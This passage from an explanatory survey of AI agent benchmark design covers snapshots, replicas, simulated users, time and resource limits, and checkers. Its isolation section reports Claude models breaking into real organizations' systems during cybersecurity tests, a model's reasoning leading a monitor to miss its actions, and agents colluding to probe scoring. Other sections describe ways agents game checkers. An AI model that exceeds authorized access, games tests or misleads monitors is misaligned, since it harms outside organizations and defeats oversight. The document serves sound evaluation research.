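Zhu and colleagues do not attribute the 34.5-point difference for Qwen to an unstable web, because the snapshots also changed several other things. To build the snapshots, they collected the pages that the benchmark listed as sources, added pages from a search for the original question, and mixed in irrelevant excerpts. A language model then summarized the texts. The agent using the snapshots therefore searched a small collection that included the evidence in condensed form, while the live agent had to find the evidence on the whole web.

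The difference thus combines the effects of missing pages, blocked pages, an easier search and shorter texts. To separate these effects, an evaluator could record exactly what the live tools returned and replay it, then change one thing at a time. For example, removing the menus from the recorded pages would show the effect of clutter without making the search easier.

### BrowseComp with a fixed library

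BrowseComp is a 2025 benchmark whose questions require long searches across many websites. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) criticizes it for relying on live search services, which change over time, as live websites do. Evaluators also don't control the documents, which makes it hard to tell whether a better score comes from a better model or a better search engine.

BrowseComp-Plus uses a fixed library of documents. *CORE* (2026), which uses the benchmark to test a search method, lists 830 questions and 100,195 documents, or about 120 per question. Some documents contain evidence for an answer, and others look relevant but don't help. An evaluator can change the search program while keeping the documents the same, and check whether an agent opened a document that contained the answer.

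A fixed library also lets researchers remove the evidence. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) deleted all the supporting documents from the search index and left only irrelevant and misleading ones. If a model still answers correctly, the answer probably came from memory or a guess. Researchers can't run this experiment on the live web because they can't remove every page that contains an answer.

A BrowseComp score measures the performance of a complete system, including its search service, on the day of the test, while a BrowseComp-Plus score measures how well an agent searches a collection of documents built around the questions. BrowseComp-Plus is therefore better for comparing models under equal conditions, but its scores are weaker evidence of how an agent would perform on the open web.

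Even when the documents are fixed, designers still have to choose a search program. UniACE's version of BrowseComp ranks documents by matching keywords and returns five results by default, while *LiveBrowseComp* uses a language model to match texts by meaning. An agent that phrases its searches as full questions might do better with *LiveBrowseComp*'s program.

Some researchers have moved the questions to a document collection that wasn't built for those questions. *CORE* includes a version that uses ClimbMix, a general collection of 553 million web documents, about 5,500 times as many as in the original collection. *CMASS* (2026) explains that ClimbMix was designed for training language models. Researchers can therefore compare what a model remembers with what it finds by searching, while controlling the source of both.

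Moving questions to a new library takes work, because a page that supported the answer in the old one may be missing. *CMASS* requires evidence that the answer meets each condition in the question and that alternative answers don't. *RIVO* (2026) instead added 30,206 documents to the original library so that each question it kept had a checked route to the answer. The enlarged library takes up only 1.8 gigabytes, but four doctoral students had to do the final checks. Several libraries are now used with similar questions, so a score is hard to interpret unless the evaluator names the library.

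### When the stored world is stale or too narrow

A snapshot protects a test from changes on the web, but it can also reward answers that are no longer true. The school question asks for the "current" headmaster and gives no date. Once the announced successor takes office, an agent with live access that gives his name will be marked wrong, while an agent that reads the snapshot will still pass with the old name. Adding a date to the question would solve this. *EverydayBench* checks against current pages instead, with good reason, since an old price or an expired offer is of little use to someone acting on it, even if it was once correct.

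A snapshot can also favor the route to an answer that its makers had in mind. One BFCL question asks for the spouse of the mayor of fighter Jon Jones's hometown. The reference answer assumes the hometown is Rochester, New York, and the snapshot supports this. A live search pointed the agent to Endicott, also in New York, so it looked for the spouse of Endicott's mayor instead. Zhu and colleagues present this as a problem with live search, but it also shows that the question is ambiguous, which is hard to see from the snapshot alone.

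The billionaire question has a similar weakness. In the stored Forbes record, Zhang Yiming had moved up to second place on a wealth ranking. An agent passes if it takes his name from this record, although the record doesn't show that he was the richest. A more careful agent might look for the person in first place and waste its remaining steps. Some of the improvement on snapshots may therefore come from agents accepting the name they find rather than from better research.

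An agent using stored copies of interactive websites is also limited to the pages that someone saved. The original Mind2Web avoids this problem by asking the model to predict the next action on each stored page, but the agent then never has to deal with the consequences of taking a different route.

### How close replicas come to real systems

In a replica, an agent can take any route the software allows, and the checker can inspect the database afterwards. *WebArena-Pro* (2026) runs 20 web applications, some with audio and video, on the evaluator's own computers. Each task starts from its own prepared copy, which lets many rollouts run in parallel.

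The main limit of replicas is the number of sites that people can build. According to Kapoor and colleagues, Online Mind2Web covers 136 live websites, almost seven times as many as WebArena-Pro. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), which introduced Online Mind2Web, attributes the lack of variety in replicas to the difficulty of fully copying a modern website.

Replicas can also be too tidy. *WorkWorlds* (2026) compared a large simulated company, built before anyone wrote the tasks, with small environments that two experts built around the same eight tasks. Agents' pass rates were 9.1 percentage points higher in one expert's environments than in the full company, and 8.2 points higher in the other's. Much of the difficulty was in finding the evidence. Agents failed 175 individual checks in the full company because they never reached the evidence they needed, compared with 63 in the small environments.

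The small environments were not always easier. On one task, agents found the evidence equally often in both settings, but their pass rate was 13 percentage points lower in the small ones. On three of the eight tasks, the best agent differed between the settings, although these comparisons use only 20 to 56 checks per agent in each setting. The experiment shows that a task's surroundings affect how agents perform, but both settings were artificial, so it doesn't show how closely either one matches a real company.

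There is little direct evidence on how well replicas match real systems. Li and colleagues describe the fidelity of environments as under-researched, while methods for checking that environments work correctly are well established. A direct test would run the same agents in the real system and in the replica, then compare their scores and rankings. The rankings could differ if, for example, the replica had no pop-ups and so hid the advantage of an agent that handles them well.

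### Tools imitated by a language model

A language model can imitate a tool that would be hard to rebuild. UniACE does this for AgentBench's lateral-thinking puzzles, in which the agent asks a host about a strange story. GPT-4o-mini plays the host and answers only "yes", "no" or "irrelevant", based on the hidden solution. A model can also imitate people, such as customers, but this has its own problems.

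More complex tools are harder to imitate because later replies must agree with earlier actions. In the Oslo booking task, the database automatically reduces the number of free seats from four to three after a booking. A language model imitating the booking system has to work out the new number from the earlier booking. If each reply had a 98% chance of being correct and errors were independent, only about 67% of rollouts with 20 tool calls would be free of errors.

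*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) evaluates such replies with a judging model, which compares each simulated reply with the real environment's reply and scores its format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and overall quality. The judging model accepts harmless differences. For example, a simulated process number only has to be valid, because the operating system assigns these numbers arbitrarily. Different judging models ranked the simulators similarly, probably because they all had the real reply to compare with.

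This measures the replies, not agreement in agents' scores. A simulator might give nearly perfect replies to most tool calls but accept badly formed calls that the real tool would reject. Agents that often make such mistakes would then gain more than others, which could change the ranking.

### Isolation as part of the design

A snapshot or replica keeps the test fixed only if the agent can't reach outside it. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, list cases in which agents with web access found the answers to their tests. Cybersecurity agents found solutions in blog posts, and web agents opened the benchmark's dataset online. Isolating the agent therefore protects the validity of the score, and in some tests it also protects people outside the test environment.

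Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems during tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the models had to break into a practice machine and retrieve a secret piece of text. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it online.

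In September, Anthropic published a fuller assessment that added a fourth incident, from January. The four incidents involved seven rollouts and four models, all in tests built by the same outside partner. None of the prompts specified which systems the model was allowed to attack. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar severity.

Isolation also failed at OpenAI in July, during a cybersecurity test. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

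Many of the agents that first looked for a way to cheat had received impossible tasks by accident. An impossible task may lead a persistent agent to look for a solution outside the environment. Checking that each task is solvable therefore supports isolation as well as valid scores, though it doesn't replace a secure boundary.

A test can also cause harm when evaluators deliberately give the agent internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a case at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, in which testers gave Claude Mythos 5 access to the live internet and it took unauthorized actions there. Live access can make a cybersecurity test more realistic, but the evaluator then has to limit what the agent can affect.

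### Telling a model that it is in a simulation

In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mostly to operational failures. The models had been told that they had no internet access, so it seemed arguably reasonable for them to treat real systems as part of the exercise. The September assessment revised this view, finding that the models tended to misread or ignore evidence that the systems were real, and that they were willing to take harmful actions to complete the task.

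The evidence is strongest for Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly described its real surroundings as simulated. Anthropic showed individual tool outputs from the incident to separate copies of the model, without the earlier transcript. These copies were much more likely to recognize that the outputs came from real systems. When the researchers restarted the rollout with clearer signs that the environment was real, the model's actions changed little, and it stopped only when the signs were unambiguous.

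The false statement in the prompt is therefore probably only part of the explanation, but it removed a reason for caution. An evaluator who tells a model that it has no internet access should first test this from inside the environment. The July report also recommends checking every possible connection beforehand and monitoring rollouts as they run.

A list of permitted targets is a safer instruction than a general assurance that everything is simulated, because the list still applies if the isolation fails. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorized, the model continued much less often. But Mythos 5's behavior shows why evaluators can't rely on instructions alone.

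The statement also makes the results harder to interpret. Anthropic recreated the conditions of the incidents in a simulation and tested whether models would take severely harmful actions. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of rollouts, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every such rollout, the model had described at least part of the situation as fake.

The models were right about that, so the experiment can't show how often they would do the same to systems they believed were real. The rates are probably also higher than in an ordinary test, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke harmful behavior. But a model that behaves badly only when it thinks it is in a simulation is dangerous if it can mistake the real world for one, as Mythos 5 did. Anthropic suggests that training may encourage this mistake, since many training environments are simulations.

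A model that wrongly concludes its environment is simulated can also mislead the software that monitors it. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it saw only the instructions, the actions and their results. The reasoning led the monitor to treat the target as simulated. Evaluators therefore need at least one check that doesn't depend on the model's account, such as an alarm that goes off when a supposedly isolated environment connects to an outside address.

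## Time limits, changing conditions and simulated users

In the Oslo booking task, the 10:15 flight keeps its four free seats whether the agent takes ten seconds or ten minutes to decide. In most agent benchmarks, the environment likewise changes only when the agent acts. In reality, other customers buy seats, airlines cancel flights and callers hang up while the agent is deciding. A test without such changes can't measure how quickly an agent reacts, whether it can watch for an event without running up costs, or how it copes when someone changes the request halfway through.

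### Environments that move on their own

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,120 scenarios built around a simulated phone with 12 apps, including email, a calendar and a taxi service. The underlying platform, described in *ARE* (2025), lets time flow continuously, and scheduled events change the apps while the agent works. In one timed scenario, the agent must ask colleagues who is ordering the cab, and order one itself if nobody replies within three minutes. The simulated clock keeps running while the model generates text, so a slow model can miss the deadline.

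Froger and colleagues also ran the timed scenarios in an "instant" mode, which doesn't count generation time. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting rose from 0.0% to 34.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet from 8.1% to 26.7%, which reversed the order of the two models. GPT-5's slowness had therefore hidden most of its ability in these scenarios. The 34.4% may still understate that ability, because some scenarios require several actions within a narrow window and the harness makes only one tool call at a time.

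More reasoning raised GPT-5's score on untimed tasks with many steps, from 31.9% at minimal reasoning to 52.7% at low and 69.2% at high, but lowered its score on the timed scenarios from 5.2% to 2.3% and then 0.0%. These models are old, but an evaluator who runs only untimed tasks today could still pick a setting that is too slow for the job.

Other tasks consist mostly of waiting. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks for ten imitation web applications. In one, the agent must tell the user when a share price reaches $500. Each application replays a script of events, normally over ten minutes. The benchmark records whether the agent completed the task, how long it took to react and how many tokens it used.

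An agent that checks a page more often notices events sooner but uses more tokens. Checking every minute for 40 minutes takes 40 checks, and the agent notices the event half a minute late on average. Checking every five minutes takes only eight checks, but the average delay rises to two and a half minutes. If every check adds the same amount of text and the harness resends the whole history each time, the 40 checks use about 23 times as many tokens as the eight.

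A better tool can avoid much of this trade-off. Maldaner and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 either a tool that pauses for a fixed time or one that monitors the page and resumes the agent when the content changes. On tasks stretched to 40 minutes, the agent completed 56% at a cost of $4.65 with the fixed pause and 69% at a cost of $0.48 with the monitoring tool. Since the model was the same, the difference comes from the harness.

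In 20 of the 100 tasks, the event never happens. Without these 20, an agent could pass many of the simpler tasks by always waiting nine and a half minutes and then announcing that the event had occurred.

### Ways to run the clock

Evaluators can run a changing environment in real time, simulate the passage of time, or skip the periods in which nothing happens.

| Clock | What it saves | What it distorts |
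|---|---|---|
| Real time | The work of building a simulated clock | Slow servers lower scores, and long waits make the test slow |
| Simulated time that includes the model's thinking | Rollouts that an outage would have ruined | Scores still depend on how fast the provider runs the model |
| Simulated time counted in actions | Exact repetition on any server | A slow model loses nothing by being slow |
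| Skipping to the next event | Hours of waiting | Monitoring looks cheap, and the skip reveals that something happened |

Gaia2 uses the second kind of clock. Its software pauses the simulation while the model responds, then moves the simulated time forward to match. This lets Froger and colleagues handle outages and rate limits while keeping the timing realistic.

*StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026) limits the agent's actions rather than real time. The agent runs an online clothing store for 30 to 365 simulated days, divided mostly into 12-hour windows. Each window allows a limited number of operations, and almost every tool call uses one. Simulated time advances when the agent has used them all or ends the window itself. Orders keep arriving. Some events come with a warning, while others appear only as a rumor or an unexplained fall in sales. The same sequence of actions always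 produces the same result, and a slow model faces the same pressure as a fast one.

The designers therefore decide how much time each action takes. Reading a report of up to 100 rows takes the same time as shipping one order, although a person would need very different amounts of time for the two. Thinking time isn't counted, so the results don't show whether an agent could keep up with a real store.

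StoreBench also shows why a changing environment needs a reference score. On the shorter tasks, the best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, averaged 0.700, while a simple scripted store manager averaged 0.764. The script passed in 97% of cases and the model in 49%. The pass rates exaggerate the difference because Raghuvanshi and colleagues set each pass mark halfway between the scores of their two best scripts, which guarantees that the best script passes. Human experts averaged 0.708, but they could retry once and the comparison used one selected result per case, whereas the models' scores are averages of three attempts.

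Skipping to the next event is most useful for long waits. Suppose an airline's agent has to tell a customer when a seat becomes free, which happens after three hours. Moving the clock to that moment saves three hours per rollout, but the agent no longer has to decide how often to check. If every skip ends at a relevant event, the agent also doesn't have to recognize which events are relevant. A partial solution is to skip only to the time when the agent asked to resume. An agent that asks to sleep for four hours will then find the seat an hour late, and the test can record the delay.

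Playing events faster than real time causes a different distortion. If an environment plays six hours of events in one hour, each minute the agent spends thinking takes up six minutes of simulated time.

### Changes between and during tasks

Some environments change between tasks rather than as time passes. Huang, Guo and colleagues introduced the benchmark ReScopeBench in November (*Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents*, 2026). It has 18 simulated applications, each with a series of 16 to 32 tasks, 352 in total. The agent can save notes on how an application works and use them in later tasks, but the application sometimes changes between tasks without notice. For example, a folder of delivery documents might move while the delivery rules stay the same. The benchmark includes 26 such changes. Limits on tool use discourage the agent from exploring the whole application again before each task.

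GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 74 out of 100 when it kept its notes and 25 when the software erased them between tasks. On the first task after a change, its average with notes was only 39. Some of that drop could come from the tasks themselves, because Huang and colleagues didn't run the same tasks without the changes. The saved notes are more direct evidence that models had trouble with the changes. After the first affected task, none of the 20 models had correctly recorded more than 37.63% of the required updates.

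A change can also arrive during a task. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on two versions of 24 tasks. One version gave the final information at the start, while the other began with outdated information and corrected it when the agent first used it. In 52 of the 360 pairs of rollouts, the model succeeded without the correction but failed with it, and in 20 pairs the reverse happened. Random variation alone would produce about as many changes in each direction, so the correction probably caused a real but moderate drop in success. Each model attempted each version of a task only once, so the results can't show which individual failures were due to chance.

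The third condition imitates a service that gives an unclear reply, such as one that doesn't show whether a booking went through. When the action had failed, agents completed 14 of 180 tasks, compared with 70 of 180 when they received normal replies. In most rollouts with an unclear reply, the agent did not successfully check the result or retry the action. This weakness would not show up in a benchmark whose tools always give clear replies.

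### Memory, processor and time limits

The computer that runs a test also imposes conditions on the agent. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the public leaderboard. Each task in the benchmark has a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic's system shut down an agent's container (the isolated space where its programs run) as soon as it exceeded that amount, while the leaderboard's system allowed brief excesses.

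Anthropic then ran one Claude model in the same harness under six settings, from strict enforcement to no limit. The score was 6 percentage points higher without a limit. Two different effects contributed:

- Up to about three times the recommended resources, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score stayed within the range of chance. Most of the agents whose containers had crashed would have failed anyway.
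- Beyond that point, errors fell by only another 1.6 points, while the score rose by almost 4. The additional memory let agents use approaches that had been impossible before.

One task requires fitting a statistical model. Some language models first install a large set of data-analysis packages, which uses up the memory before they write any solution code. Others write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library. A strict memory limit therefore favors efficient agents, while a loose one favors agents that use heavy tools well. Either limit can be a reasonable test, but scores under the two limits measure different things.

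The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. With five times the memory, the score rose by 1.54 points across 227 problems, each attempted ten times. Anthropic also noticed, but did not formally measure, that scores varied with the time of day, probably because the model responded more slowly when many people were using it. It recommends skepticism about leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points until the settings are known to match.

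It proposes giving each task a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher limit at which the container shuts down. The evaluator should choose these so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than chance would explain. Terminal-Bench 4.0 used this method to set new limits for time, memory and processing power. All its tasks now allow eight hours, and the strongest models rarely or never run out of time. Under the benchmark's new numbering system, evaluators must rerun the agents if these resources change.

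Generous time limits can also hide differences in speed, as they did with two harnesses in the Terminal-Bench audit. An evaluator who allows eight hours should therefore report how long the agents took.

### Whether agents use the time they get

A time limit caps how long an agent can work, but many agents stop long before reaching it. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested whether agents can work for a requested period. They took 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks, removed the original time limits and instructed agents to work for a full period, ranging from just over a minute to 60 hours. A timer outside the agent's container measured how long each agent worked.

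GPT-6 Astra typically missed the requested time by a factor of 1.18, and Claude Fable 5.1 by a factor of 2.86, which for a one-hour request means stopping after about 21 minutes or nearly three hours. When asked to spend 16 times longer on the same task, Astra worked 12.1 times longer and Fable only 1.9 times longer. The gap remained when Ofengenden and Andriushchenko swapped the two models' harnesses on a smaller set of tasks, so it comes mainly from the models.

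Stopping early can be reasonable, since some of these tasks are single multiple-choice questions and an agent asked to spend 20 minutes on one may have nothing useful left to do. Fable responded much more strongly to requests to work longer when the work was open-ended, such as rebuilding a program or improving an algorithm. Agents can also use the full time without working throughout. In 14 of the 158 Astra rollouts that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko could classify, the agent appeared to finish and then slept until the time was up.

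Two agents with the same eight-hour limit may therefore do very different amounts of work. To find out what agents would achieve with more time, an evaluator has to record how long each one actually worked and what it did.

### How a simulated user works

In Sierra's τ-bench, a model plays the customer. Its hidden instruction gives the customer's identity, wishes and sometimes mood. One customer is "in debt and sad today, but very brief". The model receives this instruction and the conversation so far, but never the agent's tool calls. It ends the conversation by writing a stop marker.

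The checker accepts only one final database, so the instruction has to rule out every other outcome. If the instruction didn't specify a payment method, the simulated customer might choose a gift card in one rollout and a credit card in the next. Sierra's researchers revised the instructions after trial runs, including more than 40 per task in the retail domain. The wording of the conversation can still vary, so repeated rollouts test whether an agent handles the same request consistently.

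In τ-bench, the simulated customer can only talk. A later version, τ²-bench, adds a telephone-support domain in which the customer has 30 tools for reading and changing the state of an imitation phone. When the agent asks the customer to turn off airplane mode, the customer calls a tool and the software returns the phone's new state, so the model playing the customer no longer has to invent what the screen shows.

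This seems to reduce mistakes. Sierra's annotators found errors by the simulated user in 47% of airline conversations, 40% of retail conversations and 16% of telephone-support conversations. Errors made the task impossible in 13%, 12% and 6% of conversations, respectively. The last two figures are six and three conversations out of 50, so the evidence for a reduction in serious errors is weak. The phone also makes the simulated user unusually orderly, since the user mainly acts when the agent asks, whereas a real customer might press several buttons and mention only one.

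Working through another person makes the task much harder. When Sierra gave GPT-4.1 and o4-mini all the customer's tools and a written description of the problem, they scored 18 and 25 points higher, respectively, than when they had to guide the user. Results from a test without a user would therefore have overstated how well both models perform as support agents.

### Simulated users compared with people

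Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced τ-bench's simulated customer with 451 people across all 165 tasks. They then ran the same agent, based on GPT-5.2, with 31 models as the customer. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with the most favorable one.

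The table compares people with GPT-4o as the customer.

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite wording | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changing approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers also tended to give more information at once and complain less. A person might start by saying that they need help with a return, while a simulator might give a full name, email address, order number and date. With the simulator, the agent has fewer questions to ask and fewer chances to go wrong. The study counted most of these behaviors by matching words and patterns, so the percentages are approximate.

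Zhou, Sun and colleagues combined six measures of similarity into an index from 0 to 100. Four concern behavior, one compares success rates on tasks of similar difficulty, and one compares ratings of the agent. For each behavior, if the simulator's rate is *M* and the human rate is *H*, the similarity is

100 × 2 × min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*).

For polite wording, GPT-4o scores 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. The best simulator scored 76.0 on the whole index, while separate groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. Generally stronger models were not consistently more similar to people. The formula compares averages, so a simulator could get a perfect score for politeness by making every customer moderately polite, even if real customers were either very polite or not polite at all.

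*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested how much an agent's success rate depends on which model simulates the user. On τ-bench's 115 retail tasks, an agent based on GPT-4o succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. A company that updated its simulated customer between two tests could mistake this difference for an improvement in its agent.

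They also recruited participants in four countries for 18 of the tasks, chosen to cover six levels of difficulty. With people in the United States, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, not far below the 50% average with simulated users. But the differences were much larger on some tasks. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with simulated users, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded with people only 39.0% of the time.

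Part of this pattern is probably chance, because the same five simulated runs were used both to sort the tasks and to calculate the success rates for comparison. An agent that can solve a task 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing all five runs, so the group with no successes would probably look easier in a second round of simulation too.

That problem can't explain the differences between groups of people, because the groups worked on the same set of tasks. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. For participants aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second group had only 22 people. A single simulated customer can't represent both groups, and an average over simulated conversations doesn't reveal the gap between them.

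The causes of failure also differed. In 45 failed conversations of each kind, the agent alone was responsible for 48.9% of failures with simulated users and 24.5% with people. People caused 62.2% of the failures in their conversations, for example by misunderstanding the instructions or following only part of them. A developer who studies only failures with simulated users may therefore spend too little time helping the agent deal with confused customers.

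These comparisons are limited because the human participants were also playing a role. They followed a written description of someone else's problem, and some may have misread it or cared little about the result. Real customers know what they want but may be more impatient. Seshadri and colleagues and Zhou, Sun and colleagues therefore show that simulated users differ from paid participants. This is good reason to doubt simulated users, but it doesn't establish how an agent would perform with an airline's actual customers.

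### Why evaluators still use them

The main advantage of simulated users is their low cost. In 2025, Sierra paid about $0.06 per task for a simulated user based on GPT-4.1, and $0.09 for the agent. Running all the tasks in τ²-bench once cost about $40. At that price, an evaluator can repeat every task many times to measure whether the agent is consistent. By comparison, the study with 451 people produced only about three conversations per task.

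Simulation also makes it easier to change one thing at a time. Sierra, for instance, had some simulated phone customers play a fairly confident office administrator and others an anxious retired librarian. Agents tended to do better with the administrator. When the instructions described no particular person, agents did about as well as with the librarian or worse, so leaving out a description doesn't produce an average customer.

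Evaluations can't always be repeated, partly because providers withdraw old models. Seshadri and colleagues couldn't use one of the models from the original τ-bench study because its provider had retired it. Evaluators who expect to compare results over several years would do better to use a model whose weights they can store.

### Checking the simulator

Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons and then repeating a smaller set of tasks with people. The set should cover every domain and include easy and hard tasks, and the evaluator should report whether the ranking of agents and the main conclusions stay the same. Running several simulators shows whether a result depends on one model, but the simulators may all behave unrealistically in the same ways.

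Those habits are difficult to correct with a better prompt. In a test on 50 tasks, Zhou, Sun and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people in their study. Some behaviors became more realistic, but the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the agent's success rates moved further from its rates with people. Seshadri and colleagues had more success with a narrower instruction to be less polite, which reduced the error for the groups that the simulator had represented worst. Any new prompt therefore needs its own comparison with people, based on conversations that weren't used to write it.

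Checks on simulated users can miss faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) introduced ten faults into a simulated user, such as pursuing the wrong goal, approving broken work or favoring one agent. They then adapted four earlier sets of checks and tested whether each gave the faulty versions lower scores. Three sets detected five or six faults each, and the set from Zhou, Sun and colleagues detected none. That set was designed for customer service, while the new tests involved building apps, documents and other products, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to it. None of the four detected when the simulated user favored one agent, although this changed the agents' scores and ranks.

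Zhou, Hsu and colleagues propose checking a simulator at three levels:

1. Does it rank agents in the same order as a trusted reference ranking?
2. Do its conversations as a whole show the same patterns as those of real users?
3. Does each simulated user keep the goal, requirements and manner of the person it represents?

The checks caught all ten faults, but the same researchers chose both the faults and the checks, so this result doesn't show how many unexpected faults the checks would find.

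They also compared six simulators using 351 real sessions, and none was best at all three levels. The simulator that ranked agents most accurately was not the one that behaved most like the real users. An airline that only has to choose between two agents could reasonably prefer the simulator that ranks them best. If it wants to find out which customers its agent will confuse, it needs a simulator that is accurate at the third level, and some conversations with those customers.

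## How the checker decides what counts as success

After a rollout ends, the checker can mistakenly accept wrong or unfinished work (a false pass) or reject correct work (a false failure). Which mistake is more likely depends on what the checker examines.

| Checker | What it examines | Typical false pass | Typical false failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer matching | The text of the agent's answer | An answer that lists every possibility | A right answer in different words |
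| Final-state comparison | Records or files after the rollout | An agent that does nothing, when the right result is an unchanged database | A second correct result that the reference leaves out |
| Test suite | What the submitted program does | A bug that no test covers | A correct program that lacks a detail the task never mentioned |
| Judging model | Whatever the evaluator shows it | A confident report of work that the agent never did | An unusual but correct solution |

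### Matching answers and testing programs

A checker that requires the whole answer to match the reference rejects "190 euros" when the reference is "€190". Many checkers therefore only test whether the answer contains the reference text. But then "I could not book the 10:15 flight" passes if the reference is "10:15". In their study of agent benchmarks, Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could pass 2% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 3.6% of its retail tasks by printing the entire database, because the expected text appears somewhere in it.

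Numerical answers need a margin of error, and the evaluator has to choose its size. CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce results from published papers, accepted too narrow a range. According to Kirgis and colleagues, this led evaluators to underestimate Claude Opus 4.5's performance by 17%.

Test suites run the agent's program and check what it does. KernelBench, whose tasks are to write fast programs for graphics chips, compares each program's output with that of a correct program on random inputs. These inputs varied in value but not in shape or memory layout, so the benchmark overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points. Poorly chosen values can also let incorrect programs pass. For example, the common function ReLU returns zero for every negative number, so a program that always returns zero passes if all the test inputs are negative.

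Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which agents passed 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks by submitting wrong patches. They report that 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were incorrect as a result. A few tasks that accept wrong patches can affect so many positions because the leading agents' scores are close together.

Even a correct pass may not mean that an agent's code is ready to use. For METR's *Research Update* (2025), reviewers judged whether a project could accept an agent's code without substantial extra work. Code that had passed the tests still needed about 26 minutes of fixing on average. Kirgis and colleagues cite a later study which found that maintainers would have rejected half of the SWE-bench solutions that passed. The tests may have correctly measured whether the bug was gone, but a company also needs to know whether it can use the code.

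### Judging models and agreement with people

A judging model can accept many wordings and many kinds of solution, but evaluators have to compare its verdicts with people's. The simple percentage of agreement can mislead. If people fail 90% of the rollouts, a judge that fails every rollout agrees with them 90% of the time. Cohen's κ (kappa) corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

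In this example, chance agreement is also 90%, so κ is 0. Perfect agreement gives 1.

*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a comparison on one benchmark for tool-using agents. Two people agreed with each other at κ = 0.835. A single GPT-4o-mini judge agreed with people at 0.567 and a group of three judges at 0.432, so adding judges did not help. Agreement was only 0.049, hardly better than chance, when the checker searched for the reference text.

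Caban examined 55 papers on agent evaluation and related topics, and 26 gave no measure of agreement that corrects for chance. The sample does not represent the field, because Caban chose papers to illustrate particular problems. Some of the 26 had no agreement to report, because they rated nothing or because their checker applies a fixed rule, which always gives the same result for the same input.

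### Checking records in ThinkingBox

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a test based on the final state. In one task, a customer asks a travel agent for a quiet room. The agent may say it has added the request while the booking's list of special requests is still empty.

At the start of this task, the list is empty and the support ticket is open. The simulated customer gives the booking reference and the exact preference only when asked. After the conversation, the checker compares a hash (a short fingerprint of the data) of the final database with the hash of the expected one. The hashes match only if the agent has added the request, closed the ticket with the right resolution and changed nothing else. A judging model, rather than a fixed rule, then checks whether the agent said that the room is subject to availability, because an agent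 could word this in many ways.

The checker doesn't require a fixed sequence of tool calls. One agent might read the support ticket first, and another might repeat a lookup after an error. A checker that required one sequence would reject both, even if the final records were correct.

However, a hash also detects harmless differences. The expected entry reads "Quiet room away from elevators and ice machines". An agent that wrote "Quiet room, not near elevators or ice machines" would presumably fail, unless the booking tool standardizes the text. Microsoft also shows a version of the test that checks only three fields. That version would accept harmless changes elsewhere in the database but would also miss an agent that cancelled another customer's booking.

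ThinkingBox-Bench, the benchmark released with the software, has 507 tasks in five areas of business. Microsoft ran 12 models 20 times on each task. The best, GPT-5.4, succeeded in 65% of rollouts. It solved 91% of the tasks at least once but only 25% in all 20 rollouts. On average across models, 12.1% of failed rollouts contained a change that went through but was wrong, such as one applied to the wrong record. In another 2.5%, the agent looked things up but never tried to make the change. These are the failures that a checker is most likely to miss if it relies on the agent's closing message.

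A run can fail because a server crashes, even if the agent did nothing wrong. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation* explains that its version of ThinkingBox reports infrastructure failures separately and never counts them as agent failures.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

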